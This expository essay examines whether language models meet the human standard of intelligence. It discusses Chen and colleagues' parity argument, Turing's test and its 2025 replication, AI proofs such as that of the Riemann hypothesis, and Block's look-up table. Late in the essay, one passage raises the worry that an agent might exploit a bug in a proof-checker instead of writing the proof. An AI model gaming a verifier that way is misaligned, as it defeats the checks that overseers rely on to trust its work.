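# Does the word "intelligence" apply to language models if it must apply to humans?

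## The question and the argument behind it

People disagree about whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are intelligent. Those who say they are not often point to silly mistakes the models make or to some task they cannot do. Others reply that people also make silly mistakes and that no person can do every task, yet everyone calls people intelligent.

In *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, November 2025), the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard reports a variant of this argument. Béchard asked a friend when AI would reach humanlike intelligence. The friend said it already had, because most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or better, and the standard had risen with every advance since. Béchard thinks AI still lacks something, but grants that human abilities are uneven too,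 and that we overlook this because we use ourselves as the measure. Such exchanges are often less friendly. Aaronson (2026) meant the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* as a joke about "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021. Readers on social media took it seriously and scolded Aaronson for belittling systems that had just proved the theorem.

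The reply about human failings can be written as an argument in five steps. We call it the parity argument because it is based on judging machines by the standards we apply to people.

1. Humans are intelligent.
2. A correct definition of intelligence therefore includes humans.
3. A correct definition therefore cannot demand anything that humans lack, such as freedom from error or the ability to do every task.
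4. Language models meet the demands that remain.
5. Language models are therefore intelligent.

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego published a version of this argument about large language models (LLMs) in *Nature* in early 2026. Erika Johnson, of the same university, summarises it by quoting Chen: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

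Every step before the conclusion has opponents. Few people dispute step 1 for intelligence in a loose sense, but the psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects it for general intelligence. According to the Association for Psychological Science (APS), Gopnik thinks general intelligence does not exist in humans or machines. Step 2 assumes that the word has a correct definition, and some people object because they find the word too unclear to settle anything. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question more than Chen's answer to it. At step 3, people disagree about what follows when a definition includes humans, since that definition could still require something that machines lack. They also disagree about whether a machine's mistakes should count against it when a person's do not.

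One objection to step 4 is that machines produce their answers in the wrong way. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the example of a look-up table, an imagined machine that stores an answer to every possible input and computes nothing. Another problem with step 4 is that a system that is very good at some tasks and very bad at others may meet or fail the demands depending on how one combines the results.

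### Language models and the senses of "intelligence"

A language model is a neural network (a program that runs on a very large set of adjustable numbers) that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, calls this, to a first approximation, "super-autocomplete": the system picks a plausible next token (a word or a piece of one) for the text so far, adds it, and repeats. Developers usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks, and the resulting models can do more than most people would expect from autocomplete. According to OpenAI, its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records, research a subject on the web and draft a summary, and install and test software. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis,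 a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers. In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) documented that leading models still fail at tasks people consider simple or routine, such as identifying colors. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, coined the phrase "strange intelligence" for this mixture of superhuman ability and errors that few humans would make.

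How much it means to say that a language model is or isn't intelligent depends on the sense of the word. In the widest sense, intelligence need not be broad. Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* allows that a system with a single function has some degree of intelligence if it performs that function flexibly and adaptively in its environment. By that standard, a worm that learns which smells to avoid would have some intelligence.

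General intelligence is competence across many different kinds of task. An ordinary adult has it because they can plan a journey, follow a joke and work out what went wrong with the boiler. A pocket calculator does not, because it is good only at arithmetic.

Universal intelligence requires far more than this, namely competence across every task or environment that can be computed, including ones no human could handle. Any example has to be imaginary, such as an agent that could master any game whose rules a computer can follow, however long and alien the rules. Computing theorists define a universal machine precisely, as one that can run any other machine's program. Alan Turing devised this notion, but the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, another commenter at Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have applied it to intelligence. A universal machine generally runs another machine's program much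 more slowly than the original machine does, and Easwaran reads Turing as treating speed as part of behaving intelligently.

Superintelligence is ability far above the best humans in almost every area. It too has no agreed real example. A superintelligence would be, for example, a machine that outdid the leading mathematician, surgeon and diplomat, each at their own work. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it was not a superintelligence because it could only play chess. A superintelligence would not have to be universal, since there could still be computable tasks it couldn't do.

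Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, should simply mean a machine with general intelligence, but definitions differ. Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which adds autonomy and commercial value and sets the bar above human level. Money has depended on which definition is used. Under a contract that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

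### Conditions, clear cases and off days

A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet to count as something, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it counts. Having four sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, since a rectangle also has four sides. Will Conner, also in the comments at Daily Nous, proposes that a necessary condition for general intelligence is the ability to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in novel situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. If Conner is right, a system without that ability is not generally intelligent, whatever else it does well.

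A paradigm case is an example so clear that any definition that excludes it must be wrong. The parity argument treats humans as a paradigm case of intelligence and uses them to rule out proposed necessary conditions. Suppose someone says that an intelligent being never contradicts itself. Humans are intelligent and do contradict themselves, so this condition is not necessary. The method works well for ruling out conditions, but it does not by itself supply a sufficient one. Step 4 needs a sufficient condition, because the remaining conditions must together be enough to make anything that meets them intelligent.

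Competence is what a system can do under good conditions, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A tired accountant who adds a column wrongly has performed badly, but we do not conclude that the accountant cannot add. The two are harder to tell apart in language models. *Humanity's First Exam* examines whether a model that fails an elementary task lacks the ability or has it but uses it inconsistently. The benchmark requires success on every one of several repeated runs and on close variants of the same task, whereas many older tests give credit for one success in several tries.

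The two ways of scoring can give very different results. If a model gets a certain question right nine times in ten, and each try is independent, its chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. Its chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The first figure is the relevant one for judging competence, but someone deciding whether to let the model run a payroll would look at the second.

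### Turing's replacement for the question

The parity argument has an ancestor in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which begins with the question "Can machines think?" and soon replaces it with another. Turing thought it absurd to answer the original by looking at how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", since that would make it a matter for an opinion poll. The replacement is based on a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing proposed asking whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. This question could stand in for the original, which the paper later calls "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Typing prevents looks and voice from influencing the interrogator.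 Turing saw no point in penalising a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

Turing also saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might similarly fail because it thinks in a way quite unlike a man's. Turing thought this a very strong objection, but replied that it would not matter if a machine did play well. In the terms above, his reply treats success in the game as something like a sufficient condition and leaves open whether it is a necessary one.

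Turing also makes the reply about human failings in the paper. He considers the objection that mathematical logic proves any given machine must answer some questions wrongly or not at all, and replies that humans are in no position to feel superior: "We too often give wrong answers to questions ourselves". He expected a machine playing the game to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after a pause of about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

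Easwaran and Rapaport both found that Turing's paper uses the noun "intelligence" only once after the title, and the adjective "intelligent" once. The noun refers to the intelligence of the human experimenter who trains the machine. The adjective appears where Turing suggests that intelligent behaviour is a slight departure from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation. Rapaport takes the title to suggest that Turing used "thinking" and "intelligence" more or less interchangeably. Easwaran is more cautious. In step 1, Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and add that Turing would have assumed it too, but Easwaran is not convinced that he would.

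In the paper, Turing predicts that in about fifty years an average interrogator will have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

### The 2025 Turing test

The experiment took more than fifty years to produce that result. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported it in March 2025. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), followed in May 2026 with a longer replication. An interrogator exchanged typed messages on a split screen with two witnesses at once, a person and a machine, who both tried to pass for human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which one was human.

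The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, which left 1,023 games after exclusions. The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether the interrogators could spot a weak opponent. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played under two sets of instructions. The plain version gave some background and told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The "persona" version also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

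The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. At 50%, interrogators do no better than chance.

| Machine witness | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
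| GPT-4o, plain | 21% | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked as the human significantly more often than the real humans were in both groups. LLaMa with the persona achieved this only among the Prolific participants, and its result among the undergraduates did not differ significantly from chance. Without the persona, both models fell significantly below chance among the undergraduates. Turing's forecast set a lower bar than 50%, since he predicted only that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. Interrogators were right 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 without the persona, which is within that limit, and 77% of the time against ELIZA.

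The five-minute games were short, with a median of only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of fifteen minutes each with new Prolific participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had by then retired GPT-4.5. Even with the extra time, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

It is less clear that the interrogators were judging intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and the reasons they gave afterwards were mostly about style and the flow of the conversation. A witness's ignorance was one of the better clues that it was human. Some interrogators even judged ELIZA, a program with almost no knowledge, to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models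 won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would make, and doubts that this was the sort of intelligence Turing had in mind. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, and would weigh a pass alongside other kinds of evidence. A pass is therefore weaker support for step 4 than the 73% might suggest.

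## The view that language models are intelligent by human standards

A comment published in *Nature* in February 2026 describes three tiers of evidence, of which passing a Turing test is the lowest. Chen, a philosopher of science, wrote it with Mikhail Belkin, a machine learning theorist; David Danks, who studies the ethics and policy of AI; and Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist (not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiment).

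Chen and three colleagues start from cases rather than a definition of general intelligence. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, quotes them as using real and imagined cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles". According to Daily Nous, they think that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that we can recognise clear cases, such as humans, without one.

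### The argument of Chen and colleagues

They begin by rejecting four proposed requirements for general intelligence. The first is perfection, since few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialty. The second is universality, because no person can do every cognitive task (and, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem). Johnson mentions their example of the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. Humans cannot, but nobody considers them less intelligent for it. The third requirement is a mind that works like ours, since the human brain is only one possible design, and the fourth is superintelligence.

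Step 3 of the parity argument rules out three of these requirements, because humans do not meet them either. It does not rule out requiring a humanlike mind, because every human has one, so Chen and colleagues need another reason to drop that requirement. Their imagined cases provide one, because most people would call an alien intelligent if it talked sensibly to us, however strange its mind.

That leaves breadth and depth. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes their definition of general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", and the clear cases show how much is sufficient. Breadth is ability across several domains, and they list mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. Depth is strong performance within a domain. A chess program has depth without breadth, while someone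 who has memorised one sentence about each of a hundred subjects has a sort of breadth but no depth.

They sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 they judged that the most capable models had reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third, since hardly any human would meet it. In their view, we credit people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than models already provide.

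All of this evidence is behavioural. Chen and colleagues defend relying on it because we do the same with each other. When we judge whether other people understand, we "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" rather than looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues argue that no single test is decisive but that evidence accumulates, and they see no reason to treat machines differently. Maudlin sees a reason in what we know about how the machine produces its answers, and so does Vannacci (2026) in *AI and the human mind*.

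Salvaggio raises the related objection that it is circular to treat a language model's resemblance to human writing as a sign of intelligence, because engineers build the models to produce that resemblance. But Salvaggio makes an exception for code, which either runs or doesn't. The objection is therefore strongest against the Turing-test tier, where interrogators judged largely by style, and weakest against work that a computer can check.

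Some critics say that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one only requires being able to say what would happen if circumstances were different. Other critics point out that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues respond that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good at chess as one who took a year. A commenter at Leiter Reports thinks this sort of comparison unfairly favours the machine, which has far more data, memory and energy than any person, and suggests comparing it with a human when both have the same amount of energy and space. That would be a good measure of efficiency, and Turing, who on Easwaran's reading counted speed as part of intelligent behaviour, might have liked it. But we do not usually call people unintelligent because they took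 a long time to become good at something.

### The version of 2023

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made a similar argument before Chen and colleagues did. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), they argued that ChatGPT and its competitors had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They admitted that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. But they expected people to look back on these models as we look back on the ENIAC of 1945, which was the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was far slower and less reliable than today's. They thought that fixing every flaw, including those people share, would mean building a superintelligence. Chen likewise says that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

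This was an extreme position in 2023. *Position*, a paper from that year that proposes levels of AGI, first lists two milder opinions: that the latest models showed "sparks" of AGI, and that AI would broadly outperform humans within about a decade. It then adds that "some even assert" that current models are AGIs.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig found five kinds of generality in the models: in topics, in tasks, in modalities such as text and images, in languages, and in what they called instructability. Their argument depends mostly on instructability. Earlier systems could only do what their engineers had planned for. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatment. A language model can take on a task that it first encounters in the user's instructions. In one of their examples, the user explains that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the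 same number of letters and asks for some. "Give" and "take" are one such pair.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mostly compared the models with earlier software, whereas Chen and colleagues compare them with people. The second standard is harder to meet, since a model could be far more general than MYCIN and still far less capable than an ordinary adult. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim was also narrower. It covered information tasks that people can do, that fit into words and that have measurable results. They preferred a scorecard with many dimensions to a yes or no, while Chen and colleagues answer yes.

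They could do so partly because the models had improved. The successors of systems that struggled with simple sums in 2023 reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. However, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave a warning about exams that also applies to this kind of evidence. When a person passes a law exam, we assume that they can do many related things that the exam did not cover. That assumption may be false for a model if developers have tuned it narrowly to the exam. The same score can therefore be weaker evidence about a model than about a person. This is a difficulty for an argument that asks us to judge both by the same standard. One way to avoid this problem is to set questions that nobody has answered yet, because developers cannot tune a model to answers that do not exist.

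### Discoveries in mathematics

When the *Nature* comment appeared, there was little evidence of that kind. A commenter at Leiter Reports quoted a new paper on AI solutions to open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the paper, the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems AI had just answered. Another commenter saw no reason to expect language models to produce original proofs.

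On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if we place a given number of points on a plane. Four points allow at most five such pairs, which we get by joining two equilateral triangles along a side. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than the number of points. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, calls the solution a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto calls it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that was exciting in itself.

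Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also quotes Gowers as saying that the model relied on some "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but that no human should get credit for the solution. Human mathematicians rely on other people's mathematics too, so if we judge the model by the same standard, its reliance on earlier work doesn't diminish the achievement.

OpenAI published ten more results on 1 August. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, although Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, mentions a controversy over credit. OpenAI then published hundreds of papers on 6 October. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives the October total as 377 results, most of which needed only a single prompt.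 Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes solution on 20 November, the same day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

That proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that proof-checkers accepted it, that dozens of people compiled the code, and that two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. There is also a formal proof that two of the checkers cannot accept a false proof.

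Claude's share of the discovery is harder to determine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account at length. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the right full-scale version of that plan. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me".

His example builds on an older proof of a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials, roughly speaking, take the place of whole numbers. That proof depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that a sum of length X should have a chain of length √X, so a sum of a million terms would need a chain of a thousand operations. Alpöge expected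 this to astonish other mathematicians.

Alpöge does not claim that Claude did everything, though he works for the company that makes it and might be biased in its favor. Quanta Magazine also concludes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it.

In mathematics, language models have reached the third tier, though with expert help in the most famous case. If a human co-author had contributed what Alpöge credits to Claude, nobody would question that person's intelligence. The unit distance result came with less help, but on a less famous problem. Although models still fail on many truly new problems, the proofs refute one form of the "stochastic parrot" objection, that models must fail on all such problems because they only recombine patterns from their training text.

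However, Chen and colleagues' third tier covers science in general, and mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answer. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to anything that can be definitely tested. Much practical reasoning and creative work cannot be, and both are on Chen and colleagues' list of domains. The proofs therefore add a lot to the case for depth but rather little to the case for breadth.

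In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts correct solutions to open mathematical problems among the achievements that people mistake for general intelligence. He also says that Chen and colleagues get their result by redefining AGI. That charge matters if we want to know whether what people used to call AGI has arrived, but it matters less to the parity argument, which is only about whether language models meet the standard we apply to people.

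### Bodies

Chen and colleagues define AGI in terms of human tasks, and some critics reply that many of those tasks need a body. Chen and colleagues call this objection an anthropocentric bias. In the comments at Daily Nous, Daniel Story finds that puzzling, because the definition is itself about humans. Since Chen and colleagues measure machines by human tasks, they have little reason to object when critics bring up tasks that involve moving.

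They argue that people would ascribe intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio, or to a brain in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and his physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence. Story replies that the alien might well be intelligent but would not have AGI as they define it, since it could not do the human tasks that require control of a body.

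The word "almost" helps Chen and colleagues here, because a system that cannot tie shoelaces could still do almost all human cognitive tasks. Their definition in terms of breadth and depth also avoids the problem, because its list of domains does not include movement. But a system can do a great deal in every listed domain through text alone, so a critic may suspect that they chose the list with language models in mind. Their octopus example suggests a better reply. If humans are no less generally intelligent for lacking an octopus's control of its arms, it is not obvious why a machine should be less generally intelligent because it cannot move as we do.

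Conner thinks this misses why people care about bodies. They think general intelligence requires getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. Nobody serious says that intelligence requires a human body, and many people call some molluscs intelligent. Hawking received feedback from his surroundings and adapted to it throughout his life, with technological help, so he is a poor stand-in for a brain in a vat.

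AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, get feedback. A coding agent runs the program it has written, reads the error message and tries again. If feedback is what matters for intelligence, a system without a body can have some of it, though an agent gets much less information about the world from an error message than a child gets from seeing and touching things.

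Some knowledge may not reach a model through text. At Leiter Reports, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes leave their political or economic reasons out of their written opinions, so training a model on those opinions doesn't expose it to the reasons. A commenter objected that this would be ignorance, not lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a clever foreigner may also not know how the local courts really work. Still, the foreigner would make a poor judge there, and depth depends on how well a system performs.

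### Goals, oracles and agents

Conner's other objection is that if general intelligence requires forming and pursuing new goals, current language models don't have it and in principle never could. Chen and colleagues agree that present models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that autonomy is not part of intelligence, though it matters for moral responsibility. They ask us to think of the Oracle of Delphi as a system that gives accurate answers when asked and otherwise does nothing. They hold that such a system would be intelligent even though it sets itself no goals.

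Conner thinks that they switch from "general intelligence" to "intelligence" here. We might call the radio alien intelligent, but the question is whether it is *generally* intelligent. Something can be intelligent without being generally intelligent, like the worm that learns which smells to avoid. This is a fair criticism of the alien example, because if the alien only ever sent good chess moves, we would have no reason to think it generally intelligent. The oracle is a better example because it can answer any question, so breadth is part of its description. If the oracle is generally intelligent, then general intelligence does not require goals of one's own.

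One commenter at Leiter Reports does not accept that language models are intelligent by human standards. The commenter argues that intelligence is competence in the service of a goal, and that it belongs to whoever has the goal. The user of a calculator decides what to calculate and why, so the intelligence is the user's. In a truly new situation, nobody has specified the task, and a generally intelligent system has to work out for itself what is worth doing. On this view, the oracle at Delphi is not a counterexample, even though it waited for questions, because people supposed that it had divine purposes of its own and chose to wait.

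Another commenter replied that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals, keep track of them, and go back to an earlier one when they reach a dead end. The commenter said models probably lack independent goals because companies want them to be predictable, not because of a limit in the technology. Researchers have investigated agents that develop their own goals. If the commenter is right, Conner's "in principle" is too strong.

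The agents of 2026 make it important to know whether a subgoal counts. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the goal, and Claude found methods that astonished him. An agent's freedom to choose its methods also worries people. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that as AI wrote longer Lean proofs, some began to wonder whether an agent might look for a bug in the proof-checker instead of writing the proof, a worry nobody would have about a calculator. Breitner, who built one of the checkers used on Alpöge's code, had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

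If subgoals count, today's agents go a long way towards meeting Conner's condition. If a system must also have ends that nobody gave it, today's agents do not meet the condition, and Chen and colleagues do not say they do. The stricter condition is odd when applied to people at work. An accountant shows intelligence in sorting out a client's taxes, no matter whose idea the task was. However, the accountant could also turn the client away and pursue a goal of their own.

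Apart from the question of goals, the oracle example has a weakness: Chen and colleagues describe the oracle only by its answers, and Maudlin's look-up table could give the same ones. Anyone who thinks the table is not intelligent will want to know how the oracle works before agreeing that the oracle is intelligent.

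## The view that the way answers are produced matters

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used a look-up table to argue that two systems could respond equally well to anything anyone might say to them while only one of them was intelligent. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever. If Block was right, good answers alone cannot establish step 4 of the parity argument, and we also need to know something about how the machine arrives at them.

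### Block's machine

Block imagines a Turing test that lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a very large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine only has to search the list. Each time the interrogator types a line, it finds the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line, until the hour is up.

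Every reply makes sense, but Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and wrote it down. Block compares the machine to a man who looks like a chess genius until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, and passing each one's moves on to the other.

On Block's view, language models are not unintelligent merely because people made them. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents had a lot to do with it. He adds in a footnote that a table produced by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as stupid as a programmed one. He considers the table unintelligent because it lacks "richness" of information processing. Block admits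 that he can't say much about this richness, but we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one to offer.

Block thought that a machine could be intelligent without working as we do. He claimed only that some ways of producing answers rule intelligence out. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours, and said that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". His view is consistent with Chen and colleagues' example of imagined aliens, but not with their reliance on behaviour. On the separate question of feeling, Block has since put more weight on biology. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, quotes him as saying in 2022 that the only systems we are sure are sentient rely on electrical and chemical signals, and that we would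 be foolish to think this unimportant.

Pelczar is one of the few philosophers who accept that a look-up table could have a mind. He argues that natural selection favoured brains because they made animals behave in useful ways, and that different wiring with the same effects on behaviour would have been just as useful. On this view, if intelligence is what brains evolved for, it consists in how their outputs depend on their inputs. Pelczar concedes that a critic could still say that intelligence depends on how a brain does its job, which is roughly Block's view.

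McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, defends the table as an optimised version of a program that thinks. Suppose that some computer program did think as people do. An engineer could run it in advance on every possible conversation and store the replies, much as programmers speed up ordinary software by calculating results ahead of time. McDermott thinks we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the program. But in this story the program does its thinking while the engineer is filling in the table. Afterwards the machine only plays back the results, much as a recording of a physics lecture plays back the words without understanding physics.

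*Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that Block's machine is unintelligent, but holds that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows this. For instance, the machine would fail if an interrogator asked about this morning's news. Block had already replied that an intelligent castaway who had missed the last twenty-five years would fail that question too.

### The size of the table

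A language model has a fixed list of tokens to choose from. Suppose there are 50,000 of them and a conversation is 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 750 words. Each position can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible conversations is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁹⁹ × 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

For comparison, McDermott gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any particle. Most of the 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ conversations are gibberish, but even without those there are too many. Block considers an estimate that allows only 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences an hour, which still gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

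No real model is anywhere near this size. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the Turing test experiment, has about 405 billion adjustable numbers. Even if each number could hold a whole entry, the model would have room for every two-token text (2.5 billion) but not every three-token text (125 trillion). Models memorise some passages word for word, but a model that replies sensibly to a 1,000-token message nobody has written before must work out the reply from something much more compact than a table.

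Maudlin thinks the table's size is irrelevant. In the comments at Daily Nous, he says the table shows that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, which leaves open how large such a system has to be. He adds that language models prove it can be much smaller than the universe. This last claim assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides dispute. The table is unintelligent because it does almost no processing, but a language model does a great deal, so the table's lack of intelligence is not evidence that the model lacks it too.

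Maudlin is right, however, that if intelligence is defined as the ability to give sensible answers, then any system with that ability is intelligent, even one too big to build. We could change the definition to exclude the table by also requiring that the resources needed do not grow exponentially. Block discusses this change, which draws on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He points out that it restricts what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it already agrees with him that the process matters.

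Defenders of language models can agree that the process matters and argue that models, unlike the table, use the right kind of process. They can also treat good answers as evidence of intelligence rather than as its definition, as Chen and colleagues mostly do. The table cannot exist in our universe, so the good answers we get cannot have come from one.

### Whether a stricter standard is a bias

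Maudlin also makes an argument about evidence that doesn't depend on the table. Against Chen and colleagues, he says that we have never judged people's intelligence by behaviour alone. We understand intelligence from our own case and attribute it to others when we think they do something similar. We don't know how the brain does this, but we know that other people have brains, and that is part of our evidence. It also matters that they aren't secretly reading the answers from a phone.

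Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. We can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree. But if we knew that many people had spent a lot of time making things that merely look like fruit, it would be sensible to check. Maudlin would be more willing to believe that a silicon-based alien was intelligent than that a computer was, because the alien would presumably have evolved, while a large team of engineers built the computer.

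This reasoning can be sound, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we initially think a speaker is as likely to be intelligent as not, and an intelligent speaker manages a good conversation 90% of the time. An unintelligent person with no help might do so 1% of the time, and an unintelligent machine designed to imitate people might do so 50% of the time. After a good conversation, we should be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 99%, confident that the person is intelligent, but only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, confident that the machine is. The same rule gives different conclusions because we know different things about the person and the machine.

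But the same rule allows a machine to catch up by doing something that an unintelligent imitator would hardly ever manage. Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance could persuade him that a system very different from us was intelligent. He said that performance alone never could, and gave the look-up table as the reason. This is hard to reconcile with his view that we are weighing explanations, because an explanation that needs a table larger than the universe deserves almost no weight. The engineers' intention to imitate people is a better reason for caution, but it weakens as the model achieves things it could not have imitated.

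Vannacci made a related objection in a letter to *Nature*. Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare their outputs, but Vannacci writes that "this symmetry is fictitious". We have no rival explanation for intelligent behaviour in people, and don't need one, because our concept of intelligence comes from the human case. But we do have one for language models, because engineers designed them to predict tokens, and Vannacci thinks this explains what they do without reference to understanding. To show that a machine was intelligent, we would need evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

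No machine could meet that standard, because a machine does everything through its mechanism. Oddly, the standard would also require us to conclude that people had never been intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the human brain completely.

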